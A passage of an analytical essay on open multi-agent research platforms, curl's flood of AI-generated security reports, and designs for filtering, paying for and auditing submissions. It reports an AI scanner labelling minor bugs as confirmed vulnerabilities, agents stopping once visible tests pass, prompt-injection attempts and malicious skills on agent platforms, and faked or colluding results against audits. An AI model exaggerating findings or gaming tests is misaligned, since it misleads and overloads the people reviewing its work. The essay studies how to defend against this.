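Autoresearch@home opened Karpathy's experiment loop to any agent, and participants post their results to a shared memory. BestHub's *630‑Line Autoresearch Generates 81 Agents, 2,300 Experiments and Ten Pre‑training Insights* reports that 81 agents ran more than 2,300 experiments in four days. The agents divided up roles without being told to, reviewed one another's work, and produced ten findings about how to train language models.

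BestHub is a secondary source, and its figures need some care. It reports 276 experiments and 29 improvements for Karpathy's own two-day run, while Kahn reported about 700 experiments and 20 improvements. They may be describing different runs.

Even if the figures for autoresearch@home are right, 2,300 experiments is a modest total for 81 agents. One agent running nonstop for four days would have completed about 1,400 at the pace Kahn reported, or about 550 at the pace BestHub gives. The 81 agents together therefore ran roughly two to four times as many experiments as one agent could have. Many may have joined late or run only a few experiments each, as is natural for volunteers, but the number of agents is a poor measure of how much research took place.

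It is even less clear what the experiments established. The agent that proposes a change also measures its effect, and with 2,300 attempts some changes will look good by luck. A faster graphics card also gets through more training in the fixed five minutes, so the same edit can score better on one volunteer's machine than on another's. A project could address both problems by rerunning each promising change several times on one machine and comparing it with the unchanged script. Until somebody does that for the ten findings, it is safer to treat them as hypotheses.

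### Platforms without an automatic test of truth

Most scientific questions have no score like the total overlap of a set of spheres. The early record of Moltbook, a social network where only agents can post, gives some idea of what happens when agents gather without a shared task or any check on their contributions. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) reviewed the first six studies of Moltbook, none of them peer-reviewed, in *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research*. One study found 506 attempts to plant malicious instructions among about 22,600 posts and comments from the first three days, and classed 19.3% of the content as unregulated cryptocurrency activity. Another found that most comments never received a reply. Moltbook was not meant for research, so these findings suggest risks of open participation but don't show how well research platforms work.

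Weidener and colleagues designed two platforms in response. In ClawdLab, agents organise themselves into laboratories, and each agent's role limits what it may do. Some agents criticise the others' work. A principal investigator, who leads the laboratory, decides whether to accept a claim and must check it with outside tools, such as databases and computing services, instead of counting how many agents agree.

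This rule is sensible given the risk of correlated errors, but it covers only part of what can go wrong. A tool can confirm that a cited paper exists or that a calculation gives the stated number, but usually not that the calculation was the right one or that the evidence supports the conclusion. Those judgments then depend largely on the principal investigator, and an open platform has to trust whoever takes that role.

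The second platform, Beach.science, has less structure. Agents of any kind can meet there, look for research opportunities and contribute analyses. The platform rewards agents that demonstrate scientific progress with computing resources for running AI models, which gives operators a practical reason to take part but also a financial incentive to make progress look convincing. Beach.science lets agents extend their abilities with "skills" (add-on instructions and code) from shared registries. One study that Weidener and colleagues reviewed tested 131 threatening skills from a similar registry and found critical weaknesses at several stages of an agent's work.

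Weidener and colleagues call both platforms research prototypes. They assess the designs against principles drawn from their own review. This kind of assessment can show that a design addresses known problems, but not that it produces true findings.

*Clarus* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes further in recording who did what. It divides a project into six phases, from exploring an idea to writing the paper, and each phase into smaller tasks. A participant can be an AI agent, a person, a laboratory or an organisation. Along with its output, each participant submits logs, supporting evidence and a statement of what it contributed. An audit then produces a score, a list of problems and a decision, for instance to pass the work, redo it or call in a human. The result affects how much credit the participant receives and how likely it is to be chosen for later projects.

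Guo and colleagues offer three kinds of audit. The least demanding uses fixed rules to check that the task ran, that the output is not empty and that the references to evidence are complete. A fabricated result could meet all these conditions. In the second, a language model judges whether the output is complete and fits the goal. The most demanding compares several independent outputs for the same task, which should catch an isolated mistake but may miss one that all the agents share. The prototype can't yet control real laboratory equipment.

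Guo and colleagues tried Clarus in one controlled case study, in which it generated a paper. They conclude that it can organise research into a process that people can trace and review. That is useful because Luo and colleagues found that logs and code were necessary to detect faults in automated research. But a complete record makes false results easier to investigate, not less likely, and a single controlled run does not test how well the audits work against strangers who try to evade them.

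| Platform | Who may join | What is checked | By whom | What is rewarded | What outsiders have confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EinsteinArena | Any agent that solves a puzzle | The score of a submitted solution | A public program that the organisers maintain | A place on the leaderboard | Other researchers cite the 604 result, and a separate system reported arrangements of the same size |
| autoresearch@home | Any agent | The loss after a change to the training script | The agent that ran the experiment, with some review by others | A new best result | None reported |
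| ClawdLab | Agents in fixed roles | The evidence for a claim | A principal investigator using outside tools | None specified | None reported |
| Beach.science | Agents of any kind | Signs of scientific progress | The platform's reward mechanism | Computing resources | None reported |
| Clarus | Registered agents, people and organisations | Outputs, logs and evidence | Fixed rules, a language model or a comparison of outputs | Credit and reputation | None reported |

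### The verifier or the number of agents?

EinsteinArena has the best verifiers and the best results, but this comparison is less informative than it looks. A project with an exact verifier can show its successes immediately, while a good idea on Beach.science might take months to confirm. EinsteinArena's organisers also chose problems that were easy to check and, in some cases, had obvious room for improvement. Even with exact verifiers, agents set no new record on four of the 15 problems.

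The evidence that the number of agents mattered is weaker. Zou said in his talk that individual agents could not have reached the kissing-number result. But AI Engineer points out that he gave no controlled comparison to separate the effect of collaboration from the effect of more computing. Models had also improved since AlphaEvolve set most of the earlier records in 2025, so a single newer agent might have beaten some of those records. On the Erdős problem, more than ten outside agents could not beat a solution by the organisers' own.

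Systems run by one group have done well on the same kind of problem. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes the Station, which prompts every agent once per round and starts a new round only when all have answered. The Station reached 604 after EinsteinArena had published its solution, so it may have had a head start. Yang and colleagues report new kissing-number bounds in 19 other dimensions from their multi-agent system, Qiushi Engine, with exact checks that others can repeat. Qiushi Engine also benefited from public results. In dimension 25, it took an existing arrangement of 197,579 spheres and made room for one more. Access to earlier solutions may therefore matter more than having many strangers work at the same time.

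One closed system, AutoScientists, comes from researchers at Harvard. By default it uses three agents for analysis and six for experiments, according to Scripps AI Enablement, and they coordinate only through a shared record. With the same budget for experiments, the team reached a target loss 1.9 times as fast as Karpathy's autoresearch. This suggests that teamwork can help even without extra computing for experiments. But the agents also had different roles and criticised proposals before testing them, so the gain can't be attributed to the number of agents alone. The test also included no agents from unknown operators.

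A proper test would give every group the same problems, the same model and the same total computing. Some groups would have one agent, others ten or a hundred. In half the groups, the agents would share solutions and notes. In the other half, they would work in isolation, and only the best result would count. The experimenters would also vary the verifier, and could use EinsteinArena's original kissing-number verifier and its 80-digit replacement. At the end, an exact check that the agents had never seen would score all the solutions.

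If collaboration matters, the groups that share should do better than isolated agents with the same amount of computing. If the verifier matters more, groups with the faulty verifier should report excellent scores for solutions that fail the final check, and adding agents should make this worse, because more of them would be searching for the same fault. As an example of weak tests, Zou said that agents could solve 20% to 50% of the tasks in some existing data-science benchmarks without looking at the data.

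EinsteinArena's code is public, so others could run this experiment without the organisers. It would be harder on ClawdLab or Clarus, where results may not have an exact score. There, a tester could submit a mix of claims already known to be true or false and count how many of each the platform accepts.

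## How can a project keep submissions within what it can review?

Suppose *n* submissions arrive each week, each review takes *c* hours, and the reviewers have *H* hours a week in total. The backlog grows whenever *nc* is larger than *H*. If a review takes an hour and the reviewers have 20 hours a week, they can keep up with 20 submissions a week. If 25 arrive each week, the backlog will grow by 260 submissions in a year.

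The review time per sound contribution is *c*/*p*, so it depends on the base rate *p* even though *p* does not appear in this condition. If each review takes one hour, reviewers spend 6.7 hours per sound contribution at a base rate of 15%, and 20 hours at 5%.

Real reviews can take much longer than an hour. The data-transfer tool curl runs on billions of devices, so its maintainers have to take reports of security flaws seriously. Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, writes that three or four of the seven people on the security team review each report, and that each of them spends 30 minutes to three hours on it. That makes 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report, or 30 to 240 hours per real flaw if 5% of reports describe real flaws. The team received eight reports in the week before he wrote, and some of its members may have only three hours a week for curl.

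Sound contributions also tend to take more time than unsound ones, because somebody has to act on them. Suppose it takes one hour to reject a report and eight to deal with a real flaw. Ten reports a week then take 13.5 hours if 5% describe real flaws, and 20.5 hours if 15% do. At the higher rate, the team spends about half as much time per real flaw, but its total work is about half as much again. Better submissions can therefore add to the load on an already overloaded project, which is roughly what happened to curl in 2026.

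### What a filter saves and what it loses

A project can filter submissions before anybody reads them. For code, it can run automatic tests and let a maintainer look only at changes that pass. Suppose a filter passes 90% of sound work and 10% of unsound work, and that each review takes an hour. For every 1,000 submissions, the results are:

| Base rate | Sound work that passes | Unsound work that passes | Share of passing work that is sound | Sound work lost | Review hours saved per sound contribution lost |
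|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% | 5 | 172 |
| 15% | 135 | 85 | 61% | 15 | 52 |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% | 50 | 10 |

When only 5% of submissions are sound, two-thirds of what passes a filter that is right nine times out of ten is still unsound. The filter is still worth using, because it cuts review time from 1,000 hours to 140 while rejecting one sound submission in ten. When 50% are sound, it saves only ten hours for each sound submission it rejects, and a project might reasonably prefer to review everything. A project should probably loosen its filter as submissions improve.

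A second filter helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two independent filters of this quality would raise the share of sound submissions from 5% to 81%, but would also reject 19% of the sound ones. If both filters are language models with correlated errors, the second may add little. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar sequence for research by agents: test an idea by computer, then in a small study, and at full scale only if it still looks promising. It acknowledges that every early stage may discard a good idea.

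The 90% and 10% figures are illustrative, and ordinary tests may do much worse against slop, since failed builds were far from the most common complaint in Raskin and colleagues' sample. If 5% of submissions are sound and the tests let through half of the unsound ones, only 9% of what passes will be sound.

AI reviewers can catch some of what tests miss. curl runs two of them on its pull requests, and they regularly find faults that people then fix, according to Stenberg (2026) in *curl up 2026 summary*. He says they don't replace human reviewers. AI reviewers may also make human review faster. Help Net Security reports that people who use AI estimate that it cuts their review time by more than 40%, though they say the savings shrink on harder work. If they are right, the same people could handle about two-thirds more submissions.

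A project should be careful about filtering submissions by an agent's stated confidence. In May 2026 curl received a scan of its code by Anthropic's Mythos model, which listed five "confirmed" security vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the security team agreed that one was a vulnerability. Three others described behaviour the documentation already explained, and the last was an ordinary bug.

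### The end of curl's bounty

The curl project had run a bug bounty since 2019, paying people who reported real security flaws. By July 2025 the bounty had uncovered 81 confirmed flaws and cost a little over $90,000, and Stenberg considered it a success. But the share of reports that proved genuine had fallen to about 5% that year, from around 15% in 2024. About a fifth of the reports were obvious AI slop, and the team suspected AI in many others.

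The curl project first tried questions and bans. In May 2025, in a post reproduced by Willison (2025), Stenberg announced that reporters would have to say whether they had used AI, and that the project would instantly ban anyone who sent slop. He added that the project had not yet seen one valid report made with AI help. Two months later he called bans "rather toothless", because a banned reporter could open a new account the following week.

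Stenberg's weekly email for 16 January 2026, *Daniel's week*, described seven reports that had arrived within sixteen hours. Some identified real bugs, but none described a security vulnerability. The project ended the bounty at the end of that month. It also moved reporting from HackerOne, a website for reporting security flaws, to GitHub. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) called the move a mistake and announced a return to HackerOne on 1 March, still without a bounty.

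| Period | Bounty | Where reports went | Number of reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Yes | HackerOne | Less than half the 2025 rate | About 15% |
| First half of 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | About two a week | About 5% |
| February 2026 | No | GitHub | Eight | One |
| April 2026 | No | HackerOne | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

If the bounty had been the main cause of the slop, ending it should have reduced the number of reports and raised their quality. The number fell at first, but in his email of 12 February, Stenberg said the drop might be due to leaving HackerOne, and that slop had already reached the new inbox. According to his email of 27 February, new reports arrived as soon as curl returned to HackerOne, as though the senders had been waiting. The eight reports from February are too few to show whether quality changed.

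Obvious slop was still arriving by 20 March, though less of it than before the bounty ended, according to that week's email. A month later, good AI-assisted reports had replaced the slop, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). When someone on social media asked what had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

That reply leaves out the bounty and the two changes of platform, but there is good reason to believe him about the tools. He asked other open-source maintainers whether they saw the same trend, and people from 27 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, said they did. His poll was informal and the projects that answered were not a random sample, but curl's decision to stop paying bounties is very unlikely to have improved the reports Firefox received.

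Ending curl's bounty may have helped by discouraging people who only wanted money. It's hard to say how much, because curl changed platforms at the same time and much better tools arrived within weeks. A cleaner test would keep the same platform and pay for reports only in some months, or compare similar projects over the same period.

### Better reports and an exhausted team

People kept looking for flaws after curl ended its bounty. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* and his other posts from autumn 2026, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year by November, as many as the bounty had produced between 2019 and July 2025. The project had offered money only in January 2026.

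The reports were useful, but there were too many of them. In late May, they were arriving at more than one a day, four to five times the rate in 2024. For a real flaw, the team has to verify the claim, judge how serious it is, write a fix, work out when the flaw first appeared and write a public notice. Stenberg was already working 50-hour weeks, and he wrote that his wife had expressed concern about his hours for the first time. The security reports also kept him from reviewing waiting pull requests, and in his email of 5 June he apologised for not merging more of them.

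Reports kept coming at the same pace through the autumn. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced an October release that would fix 22 flaws, compared with at least six in the April release. A better slop filter would not have helped much, because so many of the reports were real. The team needed more reviewers, less work per report or fewer reports.

The project tried the last of these in July by refusing all vulnerability reports for the month. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, wrote that this may have been the project's best decision in a long while. He recalled only one person emailing him a report anyway, which he ignored. The maintainers rested and returned to neglected pull requests and parts of the code. No emergency occurred, but he warned that reporters might have saved their findings for August, and he did not yet know whether attackers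 had benefited.

Closing the queue delays urgent submissions along with the rest, so a project that does this needs an emergency route for the few that can't wait. In September, somebody at Anthropic reported a flaw that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward. If the report had arrived during the closure, it would have waited up to a month.

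On October 26, the project began asking people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public and only serious ones in private. More than 90% of reports in recent years were of low or medium severity. Stenberg writes in *Scrutinize our assessments* and a related post that the change lets volunteers outside the team share the work, though each report takes as much work as before. However, it also gives attackers more time to exploit a minor flaw before users receive the fix. The team also began to reject more reports about strange combinations of options that no real program would use.

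On 5 November, Anthropic's scanning service, which curl had asked to join, sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg posted them over several days to give his colleagues time to review them. The team confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the remaining report suggested a fix that would have introduced the flaw it described.

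The base rate of sound contributions in this batch is either 11% or 91%, depending on whether ordinary bugs count. Both figures matter because a bug may be worth fixing but doesn't need the notices and urgency that a vulnerability does. A project could save time by sending the two kinds to different queues, but it would first have to tell them apart, and the scanner had labelled all 45 findings as vulnerabilities. Most were so minor that Stenberg is considering whether to stay in the programme. Yet the same scanner found the serious flaw reported in September, so blocking the scanner because most of its findings are trivial could mean missing another serious flaw.

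A project can shift some of the work to the person who reports a flaw. Stenberg asks for a short introduction written by a human, a program that triggers the problem (a reproducer), and if possible a fix. Without a reproducer, the team has to write one. Agents can now write reproducers easily, so requiring one is no longer much of a barrier to sending a report, but it still reduces *c* for the reviewers. The introduction may be a better test of whether the sender understands the claim, though an agent can write that too.

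### Caps on open pull requests

Maintainers on GitHub can also limit submissions without closing the queue. Since June 2026, GitHub has let them cap how many pull requests a person without write access (permission to change the project directly) can have open in a repository at once. Anyone at the limit has to close a pull request or wait for a maintainer to merge or close one before opening another. Maintainers can exempt people they trust. A later addition, described in GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level*, lets an organisation set the limit for all its repositories together.

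GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* explains that pull requests opened by an agent count towards its user's limit, while drafts do not. It argues that a cap makes contributors decide which of their changes most deserve a review. Suppose an operator's agent has produced 20 patches, two of them sound, for a project with a cap of two. If the operator tests the patches and submits the best, reviewers may see only the two sound ones. If the operator picks at random, reviewers will still get mostly bad patches, but two at a time instead of 20. The cap shortens the queue in both cases, but it raises the share of sound submissions only if the operator can tell good work from bad and makes the effort to do so.

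A cap on open pull requests also limits how many are waiting at once, not how many arrive over a month, so the sender of a bad one can try again as soon as the project rejects it. If a project closes each bad pull request in six and a half hours, the median in Raskin and colleagues' sample, someone who replaces each one immediately can submit more than three a day under a cap of one. A weekly limit would prevent this, but it would also slow good contributors whose changes the maintainers merge quickly.

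Neither kind of limit works when submissions come from many accounts. If each account can have two pull requests open, 500 accounts can have 1,000 open, whether they belong to one operator or to 500 people with similar agents. A cap also would not have affected the many accounts in Raskin and colleagues' sample that sent a single labelled pull request. GitHub acknowledges that a limit within each repository does not stop someone from sending pull requests to hundreds of repositories, and says it is looking at ways to catch this.

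Caps probably work best against a small number of prolific contributors. A maintainer of Homebrew, which installs software on Macs, told GitHub that enthusiastic users had been submitting many nearly identical pull requests, and that the cap kept the number manageable. A maintainer of AutoGPT, an agent program, said the cap had made people want to review again. GitHub chose these comments for its own announcement and published no before-and-after figures, so they are better evidence that some maintainers like caps than of how much work a cap saves.

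The exemptions could reduce the harm to reliable contributors. Maintainers currently keep the list of exempt contributors by hand. GitHub lists among its coming features automatic exemptions for people who have had a pull request merged, belong to the organisation or have an account of a certain age. An operator could try to acquire any of these signals of trust.

### When does it pay to submit?

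Caps restrict how much each account can send, while rewards and fees change whether it is worth sending anything. Suppose an operator receives a reward *R* if the project accepts a submission, and loses a deposit *D* if the project rejects it. Preparing the submission costs *e*, and the chance of acceptance is *q*. On average, submitting pays when

*qR* − (1 − *q*)*D* − *e* > 0,

which is the same as

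*q* > (*D* + *e*) / (*R* + *D*).

If an accepted submission earns 100, each submission costs 1 and there is no deposit, submitting is profitable whenever the chance of acceptance is above 1%. A deposit of 10, forfeited on rejection, raises that threshold to 11/110, or 10%. A deposit only a tenth the size of the reward has this much effect because someone who submits poor work loses it again and again.

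curl's bounty shows why agents make the problem worse. The average award was about $1,100. If an agent could prepare a report for a dollar, a reporter would break even with a success rate of one in 1,100. When a report took a person a day to write, the cost of that day discouraged most hopeless attempts.

A project can also raise the threshold without a deposit by cutting the reward. Reducing *R* from 100 to 10 gives the same 10% threshold as the deposit, but somebody with a 50% chance of success would expect to earn only 4 per submission, compared with 44 under the deposit. A careful researcher who spends 20 on each submission would give up entirely at the lower reward, but could continue under the deposit with a success rate above 27%. On this arithmetic, a deposit is better than abolishing a bounty at keeping skilled people while discouraging careless ones.

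A deposit also works better than a cap against an operator with many accounts, because every bad submission puts another deposit at risk, whichever account sends it. This assumes the operator cannot reverse the payments afterwards.

However, the calculation depends on what operators believe about their chance of acceptance, and many are too confident. Stenberg thought that a lot of the people who sent slop sincerely believed they were helping. An operator who expects a 50% chance of acceptance will pay a deposit of 10 even if the true chance is 1%. Only a deposit of nearly 100 would deter that person from the start. A smaller one would work only after several rejections, so it may never deter someone who submits only once.

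A deposit also does little to deter malicious operators. Slipping harmful code into a widely used program could be worth far more to them than any deposit ordinary contributors would accept.

### Whom a deposit keeps out

Having to pay to submit is hardest on unpaid volunteers. Their *R* is zero, so even a volunteer with a 90% chance of acceptance loses money on average. Some people would pay for the satisfaction of helping or for public credit, but a user who just wants to report a bug probably won't. The same sum is a larger obstacle for a student than for a company, and people without an international payment card may be unable to pay.

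curl's maintainers considered a refundable fee and decided against it. Stenberg had written in anger in May 2025 that he would charge senders of slop if he could, but by July he thought a fee would be "rather hostile" for a project that wants to be open. Neither curl nor HackerOne had a system for collecting one. In a later post, Stenberg added that international payments, refunds and disputed charges would create more work, and that dropping the bounty was a better solution.

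Deposits would also lead to disputes over reviewers' decisions. Of the 45 findings from Anthropic's scanner, 36 were real bugs that the team did not consider vulnerabilities. If only vulnerabilities had qualified for a refund, the sender would have lost deposits on reports that improved the program. A project that keeps forfeited deposits also has a financial reason to reject borderline work, or may appear to have one. It could avoid this by keeping deposits only when a report is fabricated or plainly untested and refunding honest mistakes, but reviewers would then have to judge honesty as well as correctness. Giving forfeited deposits to an unrelated charity would be simpler.

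A project could instead exempt first-time contributors and ask for a deposit only after a rejection. But operators could then avoid the deposit by opening a new account for every submission.

### What rewards encourage people to send

A reward encourages whatever the project counts as success. A bounty for vulnerabilities gives reporters a reason to present an ordinary bug as a vulnerability, and a bounty for the first report of a flaw gives them a reason to submit before checking it. Agents make it harder to be first because several may find the same flaw at about the same time. curl now receives detailed duplicate reports, which Stenberg takes as a sign that AI wrote them. Reviewers spend time recognising each duplicate, though only one of the reporters can expect a reward.

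Removing money doesn't remove every such incentive, because reporters still get public credit when curl confirms a flaw. As soon as the project publishes a set of fixes, others run their models over them to find mistakes or similar flaws nearby. This is useful when they find something serious, but public credit can also make it worthwhile to report a flaw that would never affect anyone. The scanner's 45 reports contained exaggerations even though there was no bounty, so some of the exaggeration must come from how the tools work or from what their makers want to demonstrate.

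Leaderboards reward rank, so on EinsteinArena a tiny numerical improvement could earn the same first place as a new idea. Requiring a larger minimum improvement would discourage trivial gains, but agents would have no reason to share small steps that others could build on. A leaderboard also gives no credit for a well-described failure, even when it would save other agents from repeating it. Tomašev and colleagues see a similar waste in science, where agents without access to private data may propose experiments that others have already rejected. They suggest a market in research data that would also put a price on negative results.

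Rewards become more dangerous when the check is unreliable. If the filter passes 10% of unsound work and the project pays 100 for anything that passes, worthless submissions that cost 1 each would earn an average profit of 9. A deposit of 10, lost on rejection, would reduce that profit to zero. But an operator who found a weakness in the filter and got more than 10% of such submissions through would profit again. Paying on the result of an unreliable filter therefore encourages people to send whatever it fails to catch.

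### Paying later, and paying for replication

One solution is to hold the reward in escrow, where a trusted party keeps the money until a condition is met. The condition could be a successful replication for a research result, or six months of use without a serious fault for a code change.

Suppose a replication also wrongly confirms one unsound result in ten, and that its errors are independent of the filter's. Only 1% of worthless submissions would then earn the reward of 100, so an operator who spends 1 on each would break even even without a deposit. This protection depends on the errors being independent. If correlated errors let half of the unsound results that pass the filter also pass replication, worthless submissions again earn an average profit of 4 each.

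Escrow would be easier on poor contributors than a deposit, because they wouldn't have to pay anything upfront. But they would have to wait for their money, and an operator who needs it for the next month's computing may not be able to. The project would also need a rule for disputed results and someone to apply it. Delayed payment works much better for claims that others can test within weeks than for claims whose faults may take years to appear.

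Replication also earns little glory, so paying for it would help. However, a flat fee tempts replicators to report success without doing the work, and a bonus for every refutation would encourage them to invent faults as well as look carefully for real ones. The project could pay the same fee for either result, require the logs and code, and use random audits to discourage faked replications. The project may not have enough money to replicate everything, so it would make sense to start with the results that many other agents want to build on. At a base rate of 5%, about one in three claims that pass the example filter is sound, so the project would need to pay for about three replications per sound result even if each claim needed only one.

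Tomašev and colleagues place payments like these in a larger plan for an economy of research agents. Participants would trade data and laboratory time, and software would carry out the contracts, paying them as results came in. For instance, a company whose old data contributed to a new drug would automatically receive a share of the revenue, and a named third party would settle disputes. They admit that the value of a piece of data to a particular project is very hard to predict, and that some of the pricing methods they consider need a lot of computing.

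These are all proposals, though some have been tried more than others. Bounties and leaderboards have a track record, and GitHub's caps are now in use, but without published measurements of their effect. Neither escrow nor paid replication seems to have been tried in an open project of agents, and curl rejected a refundable fee without trying it. A small project could test deposits fairly easily by offering a slow free queue and a second queue that requires a refundable deposit and promises review within a few days. If contributors sort themselves as the arithmetic predicts, the deposit queue should have a higher share of good submissions, while the free queue would remain open to people who cannot pay. The test would also show how many good contributors end up waiting in the slow queue.

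## Which claimed results can be checked by machine, and how?

Paying for replication only works if someone can tell whether a result recurred, and how hard that is depends on the kind of claim. A computer can score an arrangement of spheres in seconds, as EinsteinArena's verifiers do, but a claim about a new material may need a second laboratory. The main kinds of claim, from cheapest to most expensive to check, are:

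| Claim | How to check it | Usual cost | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A construction with a score | Compute the score | Seconds | Whether the score measures anything useful |
| A formal proof | Run a proof checker | Seconds to minutes | Whether the formal statement says what its author meant |
| A program with tests | Run the tests | Minutes | What the program does with other inputs |
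| A training run | Repeat it, preferably several times | Minutes to days of computing | Whether the gain holds on other data |
| A laboratory finding | Repeat the experiment | Weeks or more, plus materials | Whether the explanation is right |

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, rank verification methods by how trustworthy they are. Formal verifiers come first, and a model's own opinion comes near the bottom. Physical experiments rank high despite their expense because the outcome doesn't depend on what the agent writes.

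### Formal proofs

In Lean, a contributor writes both a statement and its proof as code, and Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks that each step follows from the axioms and results already accepted. The check does not depend on who wrote the proof or how plausible it looks, so a project can take proofs from strangers and use only computer time to reject even a thousand bad ones.

Lean lets authors fill gaps in a proof with the placeholder "sorry", which triggers a warning, and add axioms of their own. The project should therefore use Lean to list the axioms each theorem relies on and reject any unfamiliar ones. Lean files can also run programs while Lean processes them, so the project should handle strangers' files on an isolated machine.

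The Equational Theories Project, a large open collaboration, relied on Lean in this way. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, launched it in 2024 to study magmas. A magma is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into one, and the operation need not obey any rules. The project listed 4,694 short laws, such as *x*∘*y* = *y*∘*x*. For every pair, the goal was to determine whether a magma that obeys the first law must also obey the second, which made about 22 million questions. Volunteers worked by hand and with automated provers, and Lean checked their reasoning, so nobody had to trust a stranger's. According to *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), contributors coordinated on a public chat forum, and each finished theorem had a tag for tracking the status of all the project's goals.

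Lean cannot confirm that a formal statement means what people think it means. Some of these implications hold for every finite magma but fail for certain infinite ones. If an agent added the condition "finite" to its statement, Lean would correctly accept the proof, but anyone who overlooked the condition would record a false answer about magmas in general. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because an agent could prove any conclusion from them.

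Tao's project largely avoided this problem by fixing the questions before contributors answered them. The questions all had the same form, so a person could check the definitions once and rely on the kernel to check millions of answers. If an agent submits its own theorem, somebody has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, though not the proof.

### Programs with tests

A test runs a program on some input and compares the output with the right answer. If a program fails on a share *f* of all inputs, it passes *n* random tests with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. If it fails on 1% of inputs, 300 random tests will expose it about 95% of the time. Random testing works well for ordinary mistakes, but it will almost never find a deliberate back door triggered by one secret input.

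Agents also tend to stop once they pass the tests they can see. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild a program by observing how the original behaves. In 97.4% of runs, the agent submitted its work before using half of its budget, and agents generally submitted once the visible tests passed. A project can keep some tests hidden, and it should reject any submission that changes both the tests and the program.

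### Repeating a computation on another machine

Many results have neither a proof nor a quick test, so checking them means doing the work again. Volunteer-computing projects have long done this. Anderson (2019), in *BOINC*, explains how BOINC, the software behind SETI@home and many similar projects, handles unvetted computers, which may return wrong answers because their hardware is faulty or their owners are cheating.

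BOINC sends each job to two unrelated computers and accepts their answers if they agree. If they don't, it sends the job to a third computer, and continues until enough answers match (a quorum) or it reaches a limit. Einstein@Home, which searches for pulsars, required three matching answers in its first year and has required two since, from machines belonging to different volunteers, according to *The Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 discovery* (2013).

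Two computers can run the same job correctly and give slightly different answers because they round numbers differently. For most calculations, a project can accept any two answers that agree within a set tolerance. In some physical simulations, though, tiny differences grow until the results no longer resemble each other. For these simulations, BOINC can send every copy of a job to computers with the same kind of processor and operating system.

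Volunteers earn credit only for answers that pass the check, but if a job nearly always has the same answer, such as "this number is not prime", a cheat could return that answer without doing the work and usually pass. Anderson's remedy is to require extra output that depends on the intermediate steps. An agent project could similarly ask for the loss at many points during a training run as well as at the end.

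Running every job twice halves a project's capacity, so BOINC offers adaptive replication. It counts how many of a machine's answers in a row have passed. Past a threshold, it repeats only some of that machine's jobs, and the share keeps falling as the count rises. Anderson writes that this keeps the error rate low even with malicious volunteers, while adding little work.

All of this assumes that wrong answers rarely match. Suppose a tenth of the machines collude on the same false answer and the rest are always right. Two random machines are both colluders 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. In another 18% of cases only one is a colluder, and the third machine is also a colluder one time in ten. The project therefore accepts a false answer in 1% + 1.8% = 2.8% of jobs. Requiring three matching answers instead of two lowers that to about 0.9%.

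Agents can produce matching false answers without colluding. Suppose each agent has a 10% chance of misreading a certain instruction. If they all run on one model, they may misread it together. When each of two agents makes a mistake with probability *p*, and ρ is the correlation between them, both make it with probability

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

With *p* at 10%, this is 1% if the agents are independent, 5.5% if ρ is 0.5 and 10% if ρ is 1. When ρ is 1, adding more agents does not lower it.

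There is some reason to expect a high correlation between the mistakes of agents that share a model. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) analysed more than 25,000 runs of research agents. The underlying model accounted for 41.4% of explained variance, and the scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools and instructions) for 1.5%. This suggests that two checkers built on the same model are not independent, even if different operators built their scaffolds, though the figures don't measure how often two agents make the same mistake on the same task.

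A project can ask a different model to replicate a result, but models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so they may make the same mistakes. Or it can have ordinary software repeat the calculation. That takes the model's judgement out of the check, but a bug in the submitted script will give the same wrong answer on every machine. The Center for Open Science, a non-profit that studies the reliability of research, distinguishes between reproducibility (the same data and analysis), robustness (reasonable changes to the analysis) and replication (a new study with different data). BOINC tests only reproducibility, because it repeats the same calculation on the same data.

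### How often must a project audit?

A project can audit a random sample of contributions instead of repeating everything, and penalise anyone it catches faking. Let *G* be the reward for an accepted contribution, *c* the effort faking saves, *L* the penalty, and *a* the share of contributions the project audits. Assume for now that an audit always detects a fake and never misclassifies honest work.

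An honest contributor earns *G* − *c*. Someone who fakes earns *G* without an audit and loses *L* with one, for an average of (1 − *a*)*G* − *aL*. Honest work pays better when

*G* − *c* > (1 − *a*)*G* − *aL*,

which simplifies to

*a* > *c* / (*G* + *L*).

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for a contribution and saves 8 by skipping the work. To make cheating unprofitable, the project has to audit more than 80% of contributions if there is no penalty, but only a little over 10% if the penalty is 70. If an audit costs as much as the original work, the penalty reduces the average cost of auditing from 6.4 per contribution to 0.8.

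The penalty can be the loss of a deposit, earnings or standing, as long as the operator can't escape it by opening a new account. The project should choose what to audit only after it has received the complete work and its logs. Otherwise, an operator could do the real work only when it knew an audit was coming and fake the rest.

By this formula, adaptive replication has a weakness when contributors are paid. BOINC's audit rate approaches zero for machines with long records, which is reasonable when the only reward is credit. In a project that pays, an operator could build up a good record and then fake results once the audit rate fell below *c*/(*G* + *L*). Such a project should therefore keep its audit rate above that level, however good an operator's record is.

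Real audits also make mistakes. If an audit catches a fake with probability *d* and wrongly condemns honest work with probability *f*, the required rate becomes

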